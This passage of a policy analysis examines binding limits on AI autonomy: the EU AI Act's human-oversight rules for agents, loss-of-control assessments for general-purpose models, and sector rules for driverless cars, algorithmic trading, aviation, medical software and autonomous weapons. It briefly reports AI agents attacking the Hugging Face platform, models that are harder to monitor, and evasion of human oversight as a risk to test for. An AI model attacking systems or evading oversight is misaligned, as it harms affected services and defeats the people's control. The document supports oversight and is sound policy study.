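Gardhouse and colleagues' second objection is technical. Article 14 assumes that a person can follow what the system is doing in real time and halt or reverse it. Agents may act too fast for that, especially when several interact. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody anticipated those events, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. Restoring an earlier state requires a safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action.

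The paper's point about reversal is sound, but its point about kill switches is weaker against Article 14, which requires a stop function that a person can use. That person does not need to have foreseen the problem but must notice it in time. The paper argues here from how agents work and does not measure how often people fail to stop them.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes a more confident, though preliminary, position that the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents. It adds that the ban on manipulation may require safeguards in an agent's design. This does not settle whether a provider can build a high-risk agent that complies with Article 14.

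Nannini and colleagues agree that agents meet every element of the definition of an AI system, but conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. A provider must assess a high-risk system before marketing it, and certain later changes that the provider did not plan for count as a "substantial modification" under the Act. If the provider cannot tell how an agent's behaviour has changed, it cannot show that the assessment is still valid.

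The two papers identify similar difficulties but reach different conclusions. Gardhouse and her colleagues think the law does not fit agents and needs to change. According to the analysis in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the law fits well enough to exclude some agents from high-risk uses until their providers can meet its requirements. On that reading, the Act limits autonomy considerably because a provider may not sell a high-risk agent that nobody can effectively oversee, although this limit is not obvious from Article 14's mention of autonomy.

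How well this limit works depends on who checks compliance, and in most cases the provider decides whether its own agent complies. The Act generally doesn't require a regulator to approve a system before it reaches the market, and it requires outside assessment only in limited circumstances. The provider can also use the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" to argue that a particular form of control was not necessary.

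### General-purpose models and loss of control

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies use to build their systems. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. A model enters this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations or if the Commission designates it.

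Autonomy carries more weight in this chapter than in the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission, a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools can decide whether it is designated as a systemic risk, whatever its customers intend to do with it. Designation requires the model's developer to manage risks, but it does not require anyone to approve the actions of an agent built on the model.

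The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes these duties in more detail. It is voluntary, but a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign and must show compliance in another way.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model, is one of four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The company must test its model in ways that draw out its full capabilities, including when the model works with tools as part of an agent. It must also consider capabilities such as evading human oversight, map out possible scenarios, estimate the harm and involve independent outside evaluators.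 It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

The requirement to hold back a model with unacceptable risk could be a strong limit, but the company itself decides whether the risk is unacceptable. The company also chooses its own safeguards, as long as it can justify them as appropriate or in line with the state of the art. The Code lists possible measures for agents, such as ways of identifying them and monitoring incidents, but makes none of them compulsory. Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific measures for controlling agents, such as oversight protocols or model-level emergency stops, and only a brief reference to making the model's reasoning transparent.

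This causes a problem for companies that build high-risk agents on someone else's model. They must comply with Article 14, and to do so they need to know how the model behaves and fails. The same paper argues that the Act's disclosure rules for model providers are too general to supply that information.

### Dates, fines and first enforcement

Much of the Act already applies, but Articles 14 and 26 do not yet. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards will not postpone the rules automatically.

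| Applies from | Rules | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans in Article 5 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers | The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | €35 million or 7% |
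| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including Articles 14 and 26 | €15 million or 3% |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products | €15 million or 3% |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher one is the maximum. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower.

The AI Act's newest bans show that legislators can look beyond a provider's description of its product. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider can breach them without intending its system to produce the prohibited images. A provider is in breach if users can foreseeably and reproducibly obtain the images without significant technical changes and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A similar test for agents would depend on what an agent can readily do and whether anything reliably prevents it.

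National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on their own models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers and evaluate their models, with access to source code if necessary. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during discussions about these measures, the Commission can make them binding, which is one of the few ways a company's voluntary promise can become a binding limit.

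The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October, the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, publishes the newsletter.

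The first significant test concerns agents. After the summer's safety incidents, which included an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

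Uuk summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to back the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their own models. Their demand suggests that by late November the Commission had not moved beyond requests for information. There is little evidence yet that the new power restrains anyone, though a few months is a short time to judge it.

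The ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images has an even shorter record. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were dealing with "nudification" apps. The Commission made those requests under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act.

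### The benefits office as a deployer

The agent in the imaginary benefits office would be high-risk under Annex III, which covers access to essential services, including public benefits. Adding a caseworker's signature would probably not change this. The supplier might claim the exemption for preparatory work, since the agent would only prepare suspensions for the caseworker. But judging claimants from their employment and bank records is very likely profiling, which rules out the exemption even if the caseworker's review is genuine.

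The supplier, as provider, would have to enable the caseworker to understand the agent, spot anomalies, reverse suspensions and stop the whole process. A dashboard from which she can lift any suspension partly meets this requirement. Article 14 does not require her to approve a suspension before it takes effect.

For an agent that suspends payments, the stop function may need to do more than halt the software to reach a safe state. If the overseer halts the agent at noon, it will suspend nobody else's payments, but everyone it cut off that morning will still have no income. A better safe state would restore the morning's payments until someone had checked the suspensions. The supplier would have to design this in advance.

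As deployer, the office would have to assign oversight to competent staff with enough authority and support, and tell claimants that it uses the agent to make decisions about them. It could use the agent only if the agent was listed in the EU database. Before first use, it would also have to assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights, describe in the assessment how it would carry out human oversight, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The authority would therefore know about the agent before any claimant complained, which Article 22 does not ensure. The Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

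The responsibilities would shift if the office bought a general-purpose agent and set it up to suspend benefits on its own. By changing the agent's intended purpose, the office would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties in Article 14. The original supplier would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. In that case, the office would have to demonstrate effective oversight of an agent it did not build, without that help.

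A supplier in breach could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A public office might pay nothing, since member states can exempt public bodies from these fines.

None of the high-risk duties applies before December 2027. They generally won't apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless, and the 2024 text of the Act gave them until 2 August 2030. If the office switched on its agent in December 2026, Article 22 of the GDPR would still be the main EU rule against letting it suspend payments on its own.

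## Sector rules for vehicles, aircraft, trading and medicine

Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will judge for themselves whether people can oversee those systems. Regulators of longer-established risks seldom rely on companies' own judgment to that extent. In Europe, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it sells a self-steering car, and an aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate before its autopilot is used on passenger flights. The AI Act leaves both industries largely to their own safety law, though legislators must take its high-risk requirements into account when they update that law. Financial regulators do not approve each trading algorithm, but they require firms to place automatic caps on what an algorithm can send to the market.

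### Permission for a car to drive itself

An approval covers a driving system only under stated conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this domain as the conditions the system was designed for, including geography, time of day, surroundings and type of road. For example, approval for dry motorways in daylight does not extend to a village street at night.

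That regulation governs fully automated vehicles, which need no driver. Its original text, which the Commission has since amended, allowed approval for driving within a predefined area, driving along a predefined route between fixed points, and parking in a predefined car park. A person on board or at a remote site may tell the vehicle to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary, but may not drive it. The law thus allows a very high level of autonomy, but only in a small and well-described environment.

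For cars that still have a driver, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep the car in its lane for long periods without the driver's input. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, but since January 2023 manufacturers have been able to seek approval for up to 130 km/h. They must submit a representative car for testing before they receive approval.

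The driver can override the system at any time and must remain available to take over. The car must check for at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or use of the controls. If it finds fewer than two, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must demand that the driver take over. It makes the same demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, and it switches off any film or game on the car's own displays.

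The demand must intensify within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It turns on its hazard lights, brakes gently and searches for the least risky stopping place it can reach. Afterwards it cannot move off without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

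Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Regulation 157 requires the car to measure whether its overseer, the driver, is present and awake, and it sets out what happens if the driver does not respond. Signs such as blinking do not show that the driver understands the traffic ahead. But the approval does not rest entirely on the driver's attention, because the car must be able to reach a safe state without it.

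### The UN's global rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for systems that do all the driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, prove that their test environments are credible, and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also record safety data and keep monitoring performance once the vehicles are on the road.

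CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that two groups of countries voted on identical rules. Parties to a 1958 agreement, including EU states, Japan and the UK, will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new regulation as number 185.

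Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to do so within about a month, but the secretary of the working party that drafted them told AFP the date would be January 2027. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published a week before the vote, also gives early 2027. The later date seems more likely, in which case the regulation does not yet bind manufacturers.

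According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, the central document is the "safety case", a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated conditions. The draft contains requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system, but it sets no numerical pass mark, such as a maximum number of collisions per million kilometres. This lets the rules cover very different vehicles, but it also means the strength of the limit depends on how well the authority can find flaws in a manufacturer's argument.

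The UN text does not automatically change American law. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles in the United States, and the law firm Sidley thought it almost certain that the country would not copy the text into its regulations. As of March, when Sidley wrote, the United States had no federal rule specific to automated driving. The decision to allow automated vehicles rests mainly with the states. California, for example, suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

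### Who answers for a driverless car in Britain

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car with a human on the loop is therefore not self-driving. To pass the "self-driving test", a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously in a safe and legal way. The transport secretary assesses this for particular locations and circumstances, so a vehicle may pass on one road and fail on another.

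Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is generally responsible for ensuring the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's consent if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test in every authorised location. If either is suspected, the authorisation can be suspended temporarily while officials investigate, and the suspension can take effect as soon as they issue the notice.

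Under Part 2, as the UK Parliament passed it, the person in the seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way the vehicle is driven while the system is driving. This immunity ends if the car has issued a demand to take over and the time for doing so has run out, unless the offence happens because the car fails to deal safely with the user's lack of response. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or a user who deliberately tampers with the equipment to engage the system outside its authorised locations.

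Few laws restrict removing human control as directly as the Act's rules for vehicles with no user-in-charge. Anyone who uses a vehicle on a public road with nobody in a position to control it commits an offence, unless an authorised system is driving and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

Very little of this has been tested. Part 1, which contains the authorisation scheme, was not in force on 12 June 2026, and CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, which was still a draft in June. A separate permit scheme for passenger services is further along. The government laid its regulations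 before Parliament on 23 April, according to the ministerial statement *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (Lightwood, 2026).

The draft principles would hold vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which the UK government considers higher than the standard of an average driver. Respondents to an earlier consultation favoured such a standard by 56% to 39%, and several critics wanted a more ambitious one. The standard has no settled definition, but the Dutch vehicle authority is considering one for lane-keeping systems, based on drivers good enough to enter training as driving examiners.

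A human benchmark can at least be tested against crash data. The consultation cites peer-reviewed research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo studied its own fleet in American cities, and the government warns that other operators may do worse.

### Caps on trading at machine speed

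European and American regulators require automatic limits on algorithmic trading rather than a person's approval for each order. An algorithm can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first, so requiring approval for each one would end this kind of trading.

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to set limits on a trading algorithm before deploying it. These limits cover the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of trading venues it can send orders to. Pre-trade controls must also block orders that are priced outside a set range or exceed a maximum value or volume, and cap the number of messages sent to a venue.

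Firms must also count how many times a strategy repeats. After a preset number of executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The cap therefore also serves as an approval gate. Routine orders still run at automated speed, and a runaway loop stops even if nobody has noticed it.

The regulation's "kill functionality" must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. It cannot reverse completed trades, so a firm that uses it may still hold a ruinous position. Real-time monitoring must generate alerts within five seconds of a problem, which is fast for a human supervisor, but an algorithm can send many orders in that time. Pre-trade controls therefore matter more, since they act before an order leaves the firm.

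The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct market access to block orders, including those from clients, that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital in 2013.

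Both sets of rules let firms set their own limits. If a firm sets its maximum order far too high, the control has almost no effect, and a regulator would have to show that the limit was unreasonable. Still, the firm must have a limit, and under the EU rules a blocked order can go ahead only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk managers have checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

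### The point where aviation approval stops

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels by how work is divided between the machine and the crew. At Level 1, the system assists a person, for instance by picking out a runway in a camera image. At Level 2, the person and the system work as a team, and the system may take some decisions and actions itself. At Level 3, "advanced automation", the system decides and acts on its own. Level 3 has two categories, and people can override the system only in the lower one.

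EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which also left out Level 3. A manufacturer that wanted to put a Level 3 system on an airliner would have had no agreed way to show that it was safe.

If a use is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, the provider is exempt from most of the Act's duties. In aviation, by contrast, an aircraft cannot fly commercially without a certificate, so a missing rule normally keeps it grounded.

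Software that learns from data is a bigger difficulty for EASA than autonomy is. In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration certified Garmin's Autoland, which can choose an airport and land a light aircraft without help if the pilot is incapacitated. Engineers wrote its behaviour as explicit instructions and could check each one against a requirement. A neural network has no such instructions to check, so a regulator has to rely on evidence about the training data and on tests that cannot cover every situation.

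### Medical devices and Utah's prescriptions

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review most software intended to diagnose or treat patients before a company can sell it. Many moderate-risk products qualify by being substantially equivalent to one already on the market, while the riskiest need their own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

The FDA can authorise medical devices that give a result without a clinician having to interpret it. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The authorisation covered only this disease, only adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with it, and only photographs taken with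 a particular camera. Patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist, so a person still decides on treatment.

American law also exempts some software from this review. Since 2016, some software that advises health professionals has not counted as a medical device, provided that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Human review similarly takes a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR.

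The FDA reviews a particular version of software, but learning software can change after the review. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass, and the risks. The manufacturer can then retrain the model within the plan's limits without applying again. The AI Act has a similar allowance, and neither covers unplanned changes.

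Utah has gone further with prescriptions, which normally need a licensed professional. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement allowing an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor. The agreement excluded controlled substances. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system could renew prescriptions in that class on its own.

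Under this approach, the system can act without approval once it has performed well enough on a sample of cases, and a larger sample gives stronger evidence. If doctors found no errors in 250 randomly chosen cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. That rate may be tolerable for a drug with few side effects, but for a drug that requires regular blood tests, it could mean one serious mistake in every hundred renewals. The trial would need to keep sampling cases to detect such mistakes.

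### What the four fields have in common

The five questions have clear answers in all four fields, which is rare among rules that mention AI.

| Field | Who must comply | What the rule restricts | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles (UK Act, once in force) | Authorised company, licensed operator, anyone using the vehicle | Travel with nobody in control | Use on a public road | Transport secretary and courts | Suspension; up to two years in prison, or life if someone dies |
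| Algorithmic trading (EU) | Investment firm | Size, price and rate of orders | Trading by algorithm | National financial regulator | Maximum fine of at least €5 million or 10% of turnover |
| Aviation (EU) | Manufacturer and airline | Flying with an uncertified system | Designing or changing an aircraft | EASA and national authorities | No certificate, or loss of one |
| Medical software (US) | Manufacturer | Marketing without FDA review | Intended medical use | FDA and courts | Seizure, injunction or prosecution |

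Several of these rules restrict the autonomous act itself, which makes them a more thorough refutation than general AI law of the claim that no binding limits exist. They also weaken the common argument that binding limits would kill a technology, since the number of robotaxis in China and the United States more than doubled in a year to 8,000 in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News.

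### Whether the model suits general-purpose agents

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that part of the British approach can be applied to AI agents. It proposes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest levels, the user controls the agent and bears most of the liability, which shifts to the developer as the user loses control. The brief also recommends logging agents' actions and making insurance compulsory, so that victims are compensated before insurers determine fault.

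The proposal adopts the Act's rules on who is to blame but not its authorisation system, and the two are hard to separate. A British user-in-charge is immune because an official has authorised that vehicle for certain places and a named company has taken responsibility for it there. Without an authorisation, a court would have to work out afterwards how much control an agent's user had.

There is a more basic objection to extending the permission itself to general-purpose agents, and Interface partly concedes it by noting that vehicles have a narrower scope. A licence needs a task that someone can test and an environment that someone can describe. Driving has both, as well as human drivers to compare against and crashes to count. A general-purpose agent might book a flight and then rewrite a database, on instructions its developer never saw. No regulator could list the conditions in which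 it is safe, and testing it on one task would reveal little about its safety on another.

This objection is strong against licensing an agent as a whole, but weaker against licensing a particular use of it. The FDA assesses whether one product detects one disease in a defined group of patients, rather than whether image recognition is safe in general. A regulator could likewise examine an agent that renews prescriptions or suspends benefits, whatever model it runs on, and refuse permission for every other use in that field. But someone would have to decide which uses are dangerous enough to need a licence, and an agent with wide access to software can move from one use to another without anyone deciding that it should.

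Trading rules avoid much of this difficulty. Rule 15c3-5 applies to an order whether a person or a program produced it, so the broker doesn't need to understand the algorithm. A bank could similarly cap the payments it accepts from any agent, and a cloud company could cap the number of records an agent may delete. Such caps work where the harm can be counted and passes through a system that a regulated company controls. They would do little about an agent that sends one persuasive but false email.

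The imaginary benefits office has both a bounded task and a gateway. A regulator could authorise the office's agent for one type of benefit, only where the bank and employment records are complete, and require it to pass every other file to a caseworker. The agent would also need a safe state if the caseworker did not respond, as a car does when it reaches the edge of its approved roads. Here, the safe state would be to continue paying. The payment system could block suspensions beyond, say, twenty a day until a manager had looked at them. This would prevent the agent from cutting off thousands of people overnight, but it would not protect the first twenty from a wrong decision, so someone would still need to check those cases before the money stopped.

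## Rules on autonomous weapons and nuclear command

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at radar signals that match its instructions. The soldiers who launch it may not know which radar it will hit, or when. Not all autonomous weapons rely on AI, as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out, and many military drones are not autonomous because a remote operator chooses every target.

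Civilian safety regulators have no authority over these weapons, and the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Limits on these weapons come from the law of armed conflict and from the orders each government gives its own forces.

### Duties that already apply

International humanitarian law governs how states and armed groups fight, whatever weapon they use. The duty of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, for instance by checking the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be a school.

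Courts can try individuals for serious violations as war crimes, so these duties are binding limits. Enforcement is much weaker than it is for car or aircraft rules, because it depends heavily on states investigating their own soldiers.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires each state party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapon and need not publish the result. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

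Software makes such reviews harder, because an update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it. States have not agreed on anything for weapons comparable to the FDA's advance approval of planned changes. In a September 2026 discussion, the United States and France both listed the review of modified systems among the open questions, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

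### Whether the law implies human control

None of these duties mentions human control, and states disagree about whether it follows from them.

The argument that it does starts with the person who launches the weapon. Proportionality depends on circumstances that can change within minutes, such as whether a bus of civilians has stopped beside a tank. A commander who doesn't know what the weapon will strike, or when, cannot weigh the harm in advance. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN expert group on these weapons, described a related argument in a Reuters report that The Straits Times ran as *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. He said the law places obligations on states and individuals rather than machines, so some governments believe new rules are needed to prevent gaps in accountability.

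The opposing argument is that the law requires attacks to be lawful but does not specify how militaries must ensure this. In 2025 the United States told the expert group that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance but wants each state to choose its own form of control. It also claims that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye declared that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon.

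The two sides disagree less about extreme cases than these statements suggest. On either view, a commander who releases a weapon whose effects nobody can limit would break existing law, because the attack would be indiscriminate. They mostly disagree about weapons that usually strike the right kind of target. For those, existing law gives a careful commander reason to limit the area, duration and type of target, but it does not require a person to approve each strike.

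### The text the experts agreed in September

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, and one bans blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts held 30 days of formal meetings on the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted its report by consensus on 5 September 2026.

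According to In den Bosch's summary, the report characterises the weapons, confirms that humanitarian law applies to them, and calls for control and human judgment to ensure compliance. It also lists ways to reduce risk over a weapon's lifetime and measures on responsibility and accountability.

States took years to agree on the characterisation. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a long argument over the word "lethal", which China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping and most states wanted to delete. The agreed text defines a system by what it can do, and the group rejected proposals to define it by its designed purpose or main function. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon out of the definition by describing it differently. This is a stronger approach than the AI Act's, which relies on intended purpose.

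The text also distinguishes between choosing specific targets and choosing a category of target. Soldiers who identify a particular formation and send a weapon against it have determined the targets. If they tell the weapon to attack tanks and it decides which objects to strike, the weapon counts as autonomous.

Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres. If an operator has already picked the target, such a drone probably falls outside the definition, even though nobody is steering it when it hits. It is often unclear from public reports whether a person or the AI picked the target, which helps explain why observers disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use.

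States cut a good deal from the text before adopting it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or the need for predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable weapons. It also covers only humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered all international law. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed an approval gate, which required a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike.

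Even the provisions that survived are not binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the report refers only to a state's existing obligations. Austria's delegate called the outcome well below expectations but still thought it a solid basis for negotiating a treaty, and Human Rights Watch agreed.

### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed rules that would go beyond existing law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August before states made the cuts, supported the draft's ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The paper called the provisions on predictability essential because human control means little if the person in charge cannot predict what the weapon will do.

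The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people. Its wording covers weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This language closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ban would extend to any weapon whose target profile represents a person and would apply to development as well as use.

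The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. A machine might recognise a soldier's uniform and rifle but fail to detect that the soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also fears that armed groups would acquire the weapons and that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

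The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects only if those objects are military by nature, such as missiles or warships. Armies may lawfully attack some civilian objects while the enemy is using them for military purposes, but these can quickly stop being lawful targets. The paper gives the example of a bus that carries troops in the morning but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is unlikely to stop being a lawful target in this way.

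These proposals would be easier to apply than a general demand for human control, because inspectors or courts could check whether a weapon's target profile includes people without deciding how much attention an operator paid. The strongest objection is that a total ban on targeting people would also rule out uses that might be lawful, such as defending a fortified position in an area with no civilians. Russia went further, telling the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for any additional prohibition.

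### The Review Conference in November

The convention's parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and immediately stalled because Russia objected to the terms for observers' participation and blocked the agenda. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state supported the Russian demand. Russia could block the agenda alone because the conference decides by consensus.

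By then a large majority of states wanted a treaty. In October, 163 countries had voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Nine countries abstained, including China. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty at the conference.

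The mandate the conference adopted on 21 November gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to produce an instrument. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or voluntary guidelines. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president told reporters that the states settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) therefore overstates the mandate by describing it as an agreement to open formal negotiations.

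Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that states had missed the Secretary-General's goal of a binding instrument by the end of 2026. According to Anews, she argued that such an instrument remained possible and that states now had a mandate to produce a text within two years. Under earlier mandates, the experts had only to consider and formulate elements.

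The ICRC had wanted states to agree from the start to negotiate binding rules. It regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to do so and said that states had missed an opportunity. Leaving the legal status undecided affects the drafting as well as the outcome. States may accept strict wording more readily if they expect it to remain voluntary, and then resist making it binding, or they may weaken every sentence in case it later becomes law.

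Both readings are compatible with the mandate, which advances the process but does not restrict any state's weapons. The ICRC's concern seems more serious, because the states that resisted a binding mandate in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028, and the new mandate gives them little reason to change their minds.

Among the opponents, the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the discussions while the American one looked for a statement everyone could accept, diplomats told the Guardian, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Human Rights Watch's Bonnie Docherty replied that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Major powers have also declined voluntary rules, which makes a preference for them less reassuring. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that earlier in the year China,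 Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a joint text on military AI.

Reports conflict on whether France and Germany support binding rules. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, puts them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for such rules, while RBC-Ukraine puts them among those opposed to a binding law. France's own statement in September was more flexible than either account. Its delegate said that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, and that France would work towards any mandate that could win consensus.

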